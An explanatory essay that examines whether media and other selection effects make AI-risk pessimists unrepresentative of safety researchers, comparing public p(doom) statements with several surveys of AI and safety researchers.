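# Selection Effects That Make Pessimists the Public Face of AI Safety

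## Why the people who warn the public may not represent safety researchers

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and most AI researchers do not work on it. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 discussion on an online forum for people interested in effective charity, describes the technical part of this research as the search for ways to make the effects of very powerful AI "reliably beneficial" over the long run. Other safety researchers study strategy and governance, such as which laws or company policies would lower the risk. Safety researchers work in universities, nonprofits, government bodies and the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

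Safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to prevent. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises what people in the field expect. The disaster they described most often was a takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from those of humans. Some respondents rejected the assumptions behind that story, and others worried more about extreme inequality, a gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions.

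Many of the people who warn the public sum up their outlook in one number, p(doom), which is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term probably comes from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and for years it was insiders' slang. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers. It became the usual way to say how pessimistic someone is because a number is easy to compare and fits in a headline, such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

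It is a rough measure. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Hinton has given a figure above 50% as his personal impression and 10–20% after allowing for what other people think. Some estimates cover the next few decades and others all of time, and some assume that superintelligence arrives. Participants in the 2021 discussion could not agree whether losing a tenth of humanity's long-run potential would count as a "catastrophe".

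Whether a researcher counts as a pessimist also depends on the comparison group, since the word here means someone whose p(doom) is well above the group's median. A person at 30% might be a pessimist among AI researchers in general but an optimist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its bleak forecasts. *P(doom) ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask* collects examples of the spread from podcasts. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience, gives 90–99%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, mocks colleagues who accept the same arguments but arrive at lower numbers, comparing them to a "young optimistic scientist" who has no idea of the difficulties.

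### Public voices and selection effects

Most people never meet a safety researcher. They know the field through its public voices, the people whose statements on AI risk reach a general audience through news, books, broadcasts or widely read posts. Any claim about these voices depends on who is counted among them, which is partly a matter of choice. *The Hall of AI*, for example, compares 330 members of the US public with 100 AI figures picked by *Time* magazine. The members of the public feared AI getting out of control, while the *Time* figures talked more about regulation, so the public voices on this list do not seem especially alarmed. A list of people who appear on television to warn about extinction would give a different result.

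The people who warn the public may differ from the rest of the field because of a selection effect. A selection effect occurs when the part of a group we observe differs from the whole group because of how we came to observe it.

Online reviews are a familiar example of a selection effect. Suppose 200 people eat at a restaurant in a month, and 180 like the meal while 20 do not. Half of the unhappy guests are annoyed enough to write a review, and 10 of the satisfied guests also write one, so the page shows 10 complaints and 10 recommendations. Every review is honest, but someone who reads the page concludes that half of the guests were disappointed, when only one in ten was. More reviews would not correct this impression, because 2,000 guests with the same habits would leave 100 complaints and 100 recommendations.

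Surveying the whole field reduces this selection effect but does not remove it, because the researchers who respond may differ from those who do not, a problem called nonresponse bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored an invitation to a large survey of AI researchers. She said such surveys may attract people "who are keen to have their voices heard". Mitchell was speculating, and her remark does not establish whether nonresponse makes the results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

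### Four filters

An expert's view can drop out at four points before it reaches a newspaper reader.

People who think the dangers of AI are imaginary seldom enter a field devoted to preventing them. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, likened a sceptic's visit to a conference on the threats of very general AI to "attending a church service for someone else's faith". People who feel that way mostly work on other things, so their objections remain less developed than they might have been after years in the field. Forecasters and engineers who become worried, meanwhile, may move into safety research, leaving calmer groups behind.

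This filter shapes what safety researchers believe, so it cannot explain why public voices would be more pessimistic than the researchers are. It matters to readers who want to treat the field as a neutral panel of experts, but not to those who only want to know what the field thinks.

Schubert argued in a LessWrong comment that people who expect neither great benefit nor great harm from AI find the subject less important, so they join the debate less and are less visible. If that is right, the debate overrepresents enthusiasts as well as pessimists.

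The MIRI employee who ran the 2021 survey expected pessimists to be the ones who keep quiet. In this view, a researcher who calls the risk small but worth attention comes across as a sober scientist, while one who calls it large risks sounding like a "doomsday-prophet crackpot". Pessimists may also fear that a panic would speed up the race between companies or lead to bad laws. Another participant in *Existential risk from AI survey results* replied that the evidence fitted this explanation badly, since earlier anonymous surveys had not produced the higher numbers it would predict. The exchange also took place before 2023, and warnings about AI were much less respectable then than they are now, so the effect may since have reversed.

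Employment contracts can restrict what researchers say in public. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of an employer, sometimes even after the job has ended. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing information learned at work, whether or not it is critical. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers will become harder to hear as the work moves into companies, "whose interests are likely to encourage secrecy". Such restrictions could hide the views of alarmed employees. They could also make the public picture gloomier, if the people willing to give up their jobs to speak are the most alarmed.

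Journalists, producers and the ranking systems of social networks pass on only a small part of what researchers say. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate the debate and that it "tends to highlight extreme promises and threats". Taken literally, this means moderate views are left out, which would make the public voices more extreme in both directions without necessarily raising their average p(doom).

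The effects of the last three filters multiply. Suppose a pessimist is twice as likely as a calmer colleague to want to speak, then twice as likely to be free to speak, and then twice as likely to be interviewed. The pessimist is then eight times as likely to reach the public. If the employer's rules instead make the pessimist half as likely to be free to speak, the pessimist is only twice as likely to reach the public. Modest effects at each stage can therefore badly distort the public's picture of safety researchers, or largely cancel out.

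### Selection, change and misreporting

A gap between what the public hears and what a field believes need not come from selection at all. Take two researchers at the same institute:

*Ben tells a newspaper that his p(doom) is 50%.*
*Ana, down the corridor, has never spoken in public.*

What should a reader infer about the institute? That depends on how Ben's 50% came about.

Ben may always have put the risk at 50%, while Ana puts it at 10% and sees no reason to call a journalist. Ben reports his own view accurately, but because of this selection effect, readers need to estimate how many people like Ana stay silent for every Ben who speaks, and count them too. It is better to avoid the problem when gathering opinions. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, which describes a survey of machine-learning researchers, explains that the invitation mentioned "progress in the field" and offered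 money, and that people learned of the question about extinction only after starting the survey. This reduces the effect of strong feelings about extinction on who answers, though people could still quit partway through.

Or suppose Ben also believed 10% until he began giving interviews, and a year of defending his worries on stage, mostly among people who share them, raised his estimate to 50%. It would be a mistake to assume that some silent researchers must now think as he does, because they haven't been through what changed his mind. The useful evidence about their views is what Ben said before he became a public figure.

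Or both of them believe 70%, and Ben says 50% because he wants to sound reasonable. This is misreporting by understatement. Reweighting public statements can't recover the 70%, because nobody has said it in public. The reader needs an anonymous survey or a record of what Ben tells his friends.

Some people in the field do seem to understate the risk. One participant in the 2021 discussion noticed unintentionally giving lower probabilities than usual for the early arrival of transformative AI when talking to people whom high ones might put off. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though Coxon had heard the same people express fear. This is one person's account of others. Critics of the field suspect exaggeration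 instead, arguing that a safety researcher's job depends on the risk seeming high. But by the same reasoning, companies selling AI will play the risk down, so an incentive alone is weak evidence of what a particular person believes.

The three causes can also offset one another. If pessimists are more likely to speak publicly but understate their risk estimates when they do, the average public estimate could happen to be close to the field's true average.

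### The claim and its rival

In the strongest version of the argument, a researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a decade has an overwhelming reason to warn people, and will give up money, time and reputation to do it. A colleague who puts the chance at 5% may care just as much but decide that running another experiment is a better use of time. Employers restrain current staff more than people who have resigned in protest, and an editor with room for one guest will prefer someone who expects extinction to someone who is unsure. On this argument, the public will think the field is more frightened than it is, even if every speaker is sincere and well informed and nobody planned it.

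A skewed sample of opinions is bad evidence about what a field believes, but this doesn't imply that the pessimists are wrong about the danger.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* seems to support the claim that the people who warn the public don't represent safety researchers, but it covers AI researchers of every kind. It contrasts headlines full of warnings from "doomers" with "a very different story" from more than 4,000 AI researchers. About 3% of them named existential risk as their single greatest worry, according to the full report by O'Donovan and colleagues. These researchers could differ from the public voices even if those voices matched safety researchers perfectly. We also can't infer a person's p(doom) from their greatest worry, since someone at 10% may still worry more about disinformation.

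A rival explanation is that the public pessimists speak out because they have studied the question most, and that their colleagues would agree with them if they had done the same reading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, gives this explanation some support, because the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. But concern also leads people to read more, since those who find the arguments plausible are more likely to continue than those who find them silly. That would produce the same pattern even if the arguments were weak.

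Expertise on AI risk can come from years spent on arguments about superintelligence or from years spent building AI systems, and some critics think that building the systems makes people calmer. O'Donovan and colleagues draw on an older finding from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. This counts equally against anyone who puts the risk at 99% and anyone who puts it at 0.01%. It does not favour optimism, since a very uncertain person may well settle on 30%.

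The two explanations come apart over the silent researchers who know as much as the speakers. If those colleagues are just as pessimistic, knowledge explains the gap between the public voices and everyone else. If they are clearly less pessimistic, something other than knowledge is deciding whom the public hears. Both explanations could be partly true. To judge between them, a reader has to:

1. Name the group in question, safety researchers or AI researchers in general, and fix what "doom" means and by when.
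2. Compare the public voices with surveys of that group, allowing for who answered.
3. Estimate how much more likely a researcher is to speak as their p(doom) rises, and whether knowledge accounts for it.
4. Find out whom employers keep quiet, and what those people believe.
5. Check which speakers the media choose and repeat.
6. Combine these estimates into a correction of the public picture, with separate allowances for beliefs that changed through speaking and for misreporting.
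7. Test the result against an occasion when the usual restraints weakened, such as September 2026, when employees of several frontier labs spoke out.

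## Comparing the public voices with surveys of researchers

Testing whether the public voices are gloomier than researchers requires comparing two numbers, one from a list of people who speak in public and one from surveys of researchers, most of whom don't. It is easy to pick names that give whatever answer one wants, so the rule for choosing them has to be set first.

### A list of public voices

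A workable rule is to take everyone whose view of p(doom) appears in a single explainer for general readers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is a reasonable choice. It came out on 9 September, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage, and it gives the views of five people, including an optimist, the AI scientist Yann LeCun.

| Person | Stated p(doom) | Date and meaning |
|---|---|---|
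| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Undated; in 2024 Yampolskiy gave 99% for an existential catastrophe |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | About 20% | Undated, no definition |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Undated; "a catastrophic outcome" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | 10–20% | "More recently" than the others, no definition |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Undated; in 2023 LeCun said below 1% |

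The older figures for Yampolskiy and LeCun come from social media posts that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites. The five estimates don't all measure the same thing, as Axios warns.

Counting LeCun as 1% and taking the middle of each range gives a rough median of 17.5% and a mean of about 31% for the five. Yampolskiy's estimate accounts for most of the difference, and without it the mean falls to 13%. Adding Robert Miles, the science communicator who gives 90–99%, to the original five raises the mean to 41%. Hinton's personal impression is above 50%, but he gives 10–20% after allowing for what others think. Using his personal figure instead would raise the mean of the original five to at least 38%. The median stays between 16% and 20% in all of these versions. Anyone who cites an "average" for the public voices should therefore say whether it is the mean or the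 median.

Changing the rule for choosing the public voices affects the comparison more than replacing one name. In the same week, Zeteo published a list of nine AI experts under a headline about the apocalypse. Zeteo was collecting warnings, so LeCun could not have appeared on it. Another rule would include only safety researchers at frontier labs who gave a figure that month. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also said more than 10%. These are lower bounds, but taken at face value they are below the median of the five people in the table. Only one of those five, Yampolskiy, is listed there as a safety scientist. The others are famous AI scientists and heads of companies,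 so people who think they are hearing from safety researchers are often hearing from scientists in other fields of AI or from executives.

The best way to choose the public voices would probably be to count whom the press quotes most often over a year. But many people who warn about AI never give an overall probability of catastrophe. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better ways of aligning it, and says "most people could die" in that case. We can't infer Christiano's p(doom) from this without knowing how likely he thinks it is that humanity will build superintelligence that way.

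Lists of p(doom) figures can also leave out optimists who decline to give a number. LeCun and Hinton both say that any estimate is a guess, but Hinton, who calls such numbers a "gut feeling", gives one anyway, so a list of numbers includes him and not LeCun. If people who think the danger is remote are also more likely to find the question silly, every collection of p(doom) figures will be too high, even if its compiler doesn't want to alarm anyone.

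Estimates also lose their time limits when people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. The article correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as covering "the next decade", but a few lines later restates it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The same probability over less than half the time is a far more pessimistic claim. Even a correctly reported number may mean different things to the speaker and the listener. Axios observes that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas outsiders compare it to the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug.

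### What AI researchers answer

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled the field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Scientific American, about 20,000 were invited, so roughly one in seven answered.

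One version of the extinction question set no time limit and asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Since the less worried half of respondents gave 5% at most, the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%. A journalist could honestly give readers very different impressions of the same answers by reporting either that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of disaster or that half of AI researchers see, on average, a chance of more than one in four.

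Another number, 3%, is almost as well known, and people often mistake it for an answer to the same question. It comes from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that it reached a wider audience on 21 April 2026, when Elizabeth Gibney discussed it in *Nature* under the headline "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?"

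O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and offered no payment. The team's published response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3% of those invited) finished it, and the final dataset includes 4,260 (4.3%).

The 3% is the share of answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" that mentioned existential risk. The team sorted 3,718 open-ended answers by hand into 51 categories. About 125 people, or 3.4%, mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

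Nobody in this survey gave a probability of extinction, so the 3% neither confirms nor contradicts the 5% from AI Impacts. The headline on the Intelligibberish page is wrong because the other 97% may also worry about the apocalypse, as their second or third concern. Responsible AI UK published an article by a member of the survey team that contains a milder version of the same mistake. Its title is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, followed by the answer "Our survey suggests not". Intelligibberish also calls the respondents "the people actually building the systems", though 77% of them worked at universities or research organisations.

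The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. Other categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories. That is more than any single category received, but merging malicious use with misuse in the same way could give 20%. Under any grouping, most AI researchers asked for one worry think of what people will do with AI.

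Other answers in the survey are harder to reconcile with the 5%. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about the balance of benefits and risks, 87% said that the benefits outweigh or match the risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater. A person who took a 5% chance of human extinction seriously would need to expect enormous benefits to think that they at least match the risks. Some researchers do expect such benefits, but others may have answered 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

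*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum essay, makes a general version of this objection, arguing that most machine-learning researchers have no mental state that corresponds to a probability of AI catastrophe. They will give a number if asked, but they didn't have it before and don't act on it afterwards. If so, the median of 5% is partly a product of the questionnaire. The public voices have usually thought about their figures for longer, so the comparison may be between considered opinions and improvised ones.

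Neither survey shows that AI researchers are untroubled. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a poll of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Researchers may also have become more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This is a view about policy, which a researcher could hold whether they put the risk at 3% or 60%. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that only a few campaigners are alarmed.

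### What safety researchers and their leaders answer

People who work on long-term risks from AI are the most important group for this comparison, but the data on them are the thinnest. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote to about 117 of them, and 44 replied, a much better response rate than the large surveys achieve. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports the answers to two questions. The first asked how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The second asked how likely the same outcome is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%. Both questions cover more outcomes than extinction, and the survey is five years old.

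Severin Field's more recent survey separates safety researchers from other experts, but it contains no probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports these averages, among others:

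| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best humans. Safety researchers differ greatly from both other groups on the first three statements, but all three groups lean the same way on the last. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These people are neither doomers nor dismissive, and neither side in a debate between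 Yampolskiy and LeCun would represent them.

The survey's averages for safety researchers call for caution. Each is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that it is based on seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

Field's survey also included an experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random. One was an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out the case for concern, and another was a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction. Opinions moved only slightly, and the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. This is slight evidence against the idea that calm researchers would agree with the public pessimists if they did the same reading, though five minutes with an excerpt is a poor substitute for years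 of study.

The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees in February 2026, asking for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people, or 15%, gave 70% or more.

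The wording does not mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic that ended humanity would also count. It also combines human extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some respondents wanted to keep separate. One put extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and pointed out that a world no longer run by humans might still be good. For both reasons, a newspaper would be wrong to report the 25% as the chance that AI kills everyone.

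One critic of the survey wrote that the summit's organisers choose guests partly for agreement with a particular set of ideas, and guessed that these ideas represent about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another listed groups that the summit might underrepresent, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. The first two groups are mostly gloomier than the summit's median respondent and the third is probably calmer, so a wider invitation list could have moved the result either way.

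The closest thing to a survey of frontier lab staff is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities about AI that does AI research. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. That is a reason to expect higher p(doom)s inside the labs, since many catastrophe scenarios begin with such growth. But the interviewers chose participants for the diversity of their views, so the interviews are more useful for collecting arguments than for estimating how many people hold each view.

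The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) announced a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, carried out with the research group MIT FutureTech. These specialists regard AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. This result can't be included in a comparison of p(doom)s because it isn't a probability and doesn't concern the survival of the species.

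The other panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions the same people repeatedly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its eighth wave, which asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and members of the public about AI's overall effect on society. Such figures are easy to misreport, as an earlier wave showed. The institute had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert predicted 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but someone who felt sure that progress would be slow could still expect a quarter of the panel to judge otherwise. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment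 under *Introducing LEAP*.

### How the gap depends on the comparison group

Three surveys gave numbers that can stand beside the 17.5% median of the five people in the Axios explainer.

| Group | Survey | Answers | What counts as doom | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| Safety researchers | *Existential risk from AI survey results*, 2021 | 44 | A much less valuable future because AI systems don't do what was intended | 30% |
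| Safety leaders | Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The public voices look much more pessimistic than AI researchers, with a median three and a half times as high, but slightly more optimistic than the safety leaders. The means show the same pattern, at 31% for the public voices, 16% for AI researchers and 34% for the safety leaders. So, at least on this list, the claim that public voices are gloomier than the people they supposedly represent holds for AI researchers in general but not for safety leaders.

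The two groups hardly overlap, though the two claims are easy to confuse. In the published data, the lowest answer from a safety leader at the summit was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

Yampolskiy, Miles and Eliezer Yudkowsky all give estimates far above 25%, and someone who knew the field only through them would overestimate its pessimism, whichever group they had in mind. Still, about one safety leader in seven gave 70% or more, a similar share to the Axios explainer, where one of the five people did. The explainer includes no one between 25% and 70%, the range that contained more than a quarter of the summit's answers.

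None of these comparisons is exact. The safety leaders' question had an earlier deadline than the AI researchers' question, which should lower the leaders' estimates, but it included more causes of disaster, which should raise them. AI also improved enormously between October 2023 and September 2026, so part of the gap between AI researchers and the public voices could reflect developments over those three years. A new survey of AI researchers with the 2023 wording would show how much.

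The wording of the question can't explain everything, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The study lists several possible reasons for the difference from 5%, including a gap of two years, multiple-choice bands in place of free answers and an added phrase about AI development going "unimpeded". The most obvious reason it lists is that these people had chosen to attend a talk about existential risk from AI. If people who choose to attend a talk can give estimates ten times as high, survey results might also depend on who chooses to respond.

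### Who answers surveys

Between 86% and 96% of the people invited to the large surveys are missing from the results. This could bias the results if they differ from the people who answered, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gives a reason to think that some do. Scientific American reports that he declined the AI Impacts survey in 2023 after reading the questions, because many came from what he called the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics reacted like this, the true median is below 5%. For example, if researchers whose estimate was 5% or above were twice as likely to answer as the others, they would make up a third of the field instead of half.

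Surveys could also underrepresent pessimists. A researcher who worries about extinction may be too busy to answer, or may think that a survey run by people who already agree will change nothing. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit and measure participation bias. Organisers can use such checks to compare response rates between groups they can identify in advance, such as people in different countries or at different career stages, but not between optimists and pessimists, because the opinions of people who never answered are unknown.

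The surveys should have different biases, which makes agreement between them stronger evidence. The AI Impacts invitation did not mention extinction, so the topic could not put sceptics off before they opened the survey. The London team asked for worries of any kind, which should attract people with opinions about AI's effects in general. O'Donovan and colleagues admit that their respondents are probably not perfectly representative, and Field thinks that experts with an interest in safety may have been more likely to take part. Yet all three surveys found many AI researchers who take major risks from AI seriously but do not expect them to end in extinction. Their different biases would be unlikely to produce this shared result if most researchers expected extinction or thought that nothing could go wrong.

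Respondents may also adjust their answers to the person who asks. In the discussion of the 2021 results, Bensinger acknowledged that his working at MIRI might have influenced the replies. One commenter was surprised by how much this and similar factors seemed to matter. Another possibility raised there was that people who attach their names to an estimate tend to have lower ones. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk. The same objection would be just as reasonable against a university team that set out to test whether public debate exaggerates extreme threats, though nobody has made it.

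### Who enters the field

Surveys of safety researchers also have a selection problem that a perfect response rate would not remove, because worry is one of the reasons people choose to become safety researchers. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced a move from mathematics to AI safety. Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. His move shifted a pessimist from the population covered by surveys of mathematicians to the one covered by surveys of safety researchers.

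Gowers, also a mathematician, came closer to the field for another reason. He was less concerned about extinction than Tsimerman, but agreed to advise the institute Tsimerman founded because he did not know how concerned he ought to be. He also repeats an argument that should appeal to people who think extinction is unlikely. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 2% to 1.9%. So a person needn't be a pessimist to find safety research worthwhile, and differences in who enters the field can't fully explain its high risk estimates unless people who put the risk at 2% mostly ignore this argument.

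People who think AI poses little risk may well ignore the field of AI safety. They may also enter it and then change their minds, since newcomers spend their days with worried colleagues and the evidence that worries them. A single survey can't separate these explanations for safety researchers' pessimism. That would require asking students for their p(doom) before they choose a career and again several years later.

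Selection can affect arguments as well as people. In a 2023 essay about his own doubts, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that a small, clever community has spent years looking for arguments that AI will be catastrophic, and that no community of similar size and energy has looked for arguments that it won't. Arguments for danger also spread better, because people who believe them feel a duty to pass them on, while people who find a good reason to stay calm have little to do about it. A newcomer will then meet many polished arguments for alarm and a few rough ones against it, even if the rough ones are right.

 

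The effect on a careful reader can be large. Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If hardly anyone has searched for arguments, a persuasive one might have a 60% chance of turning up if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, and reading it should raise the reader's estimate to 24%. After capable people have searched for years, a persuasive argument will probably exist either way, say with 95% probability if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't. The same argument should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 6%.

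Sempere's point doesn't refute any particular argument, and readers who can check an argument's steps have less need to ask how it was found. The search for arguments has not been entirely one-sided either, since AI companies have had the money and the motive to look for reassuring ones. The point matters most for people who judge the case by how convincing it feels. Like selection into the field, it could explain part of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else, but not a gap between safety researchers and the public voices.

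Superforecasters have tended to give lower estimates than specialists in AI risk. They seem a useful check because they are practised at estimating probabilities and have no career in AI safety to protect. But one reply to Sempere was that their lower estimates may also reflect a selection effect, because forecasters who became worried may have left for safety work. If 80 of 100 forecasters put the risk at 1% and the other 20 put it at 30%, their mean is 6.8%. If 15 of the worried ones then leave to work on safety, a survey would find a mean of 2.7% among the remaining forecasters and 30% among the newcomers to safety research, although nobody had changed their mind.

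## Judging how far urgency decides who speaks

Pessimists may speak more than their colleagues because they see more to lose by staying silent. Written as a rule, this argument holds that a researcher speaks when

p × d × V > c

where p is the probability of catastrophe, d is the share of that risk the researcher expects to remove by speaking, V is the value at stake, and c is the cost of speaking, including the work it displaces.

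Suppose two AI researchers each take V to be the lives of eight billion people. Both expect a year of interviews and articles to remove one part in 100 million of the risk, and both could otherwise spend the year on a medical project that would save ten lives. For the researcher who puts p at 5%, speaking is worth 0.05 × 0.00000001 × 8 billion, or 4 lives, so the medical project is the better choice. For the researcher who puts p at 50%, speaking is worth 40 lives. With these numbers, only researchers who put p above 12.5% should speak.

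The result depends heavily on d, though, and nobody knows how to measure d.

| Share of the risk removed by speaking | Lives saved if p is 5% | Lives saved if p is 50% | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in a billion | 0.4 | 4 | Neither |
| One part in 100 million | 4 | 40 | Only the pessimist |
| One part in 10 million | 40 | 400 | Both |

Two researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and 50% differ by a factor of ten, but two colleagues could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much good an interview does. The researcher at 5% may have more reason to speak if she is good on television and the other is shy.

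The argument is weaker still for safety researchers, because the work they would give up also reduces the risk. If their research would remove a share t of the risk, it is worth p × t × V. Speaking is worth more whenever d is larger than t, whatever the value of p. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore make the same choice if they agree about d and t. Their probabilities still matter for personal sacrifices such as lost income, which do not grow with p, so a pessimist should be more willing to make them. Urgency can explain why someone gives up a salary to warn people, but not why they choose that over research.

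Few people do this arithmetic. Someone who expects disaster may speak out of fear, or from a sense of duty that doesn't depend on the chance of success, and either motive would make pessimists speak more than the inequality predicts.

### When pessimists stay silent

A fatalist has little reason to speak. Someone with a p of 99% who thinks a year of warnings would remove one ten-billionth of the risk would expect to save 0.8 lives, fewer than the medical project would save. The most hopeless researchers may therefore be missing from the public debate.

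The best-known pessimists are not fatalists in this sense. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, but also says "I don't think it's inevitable". The title of his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional statement. Someone could be almost certain it is true and still have a moderate p(doom) if they expected governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They would have a high d and would sound gloomier than their p(doom) would suggest.

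Worried researchers may also think they can do more good quietly. Soares advised Jacob Coxon to consider organising colleagues at Anthropic instead of resigning, and was later "super glad" that Coxon ignored the advice. Even someone who has spent years thinking about how to warn people can misjudge d.

For some researchers, d may be negative. One commenter on a 2025 essay by Soares wrote that, to someone who puts the risk at about 25%, the campaign to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. The commenter compared the campaign to Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's regime had to end, when so much depended on how it ended. A person who thinks this way might welcome a careful halt to AI development and still refuse to call for one on television.

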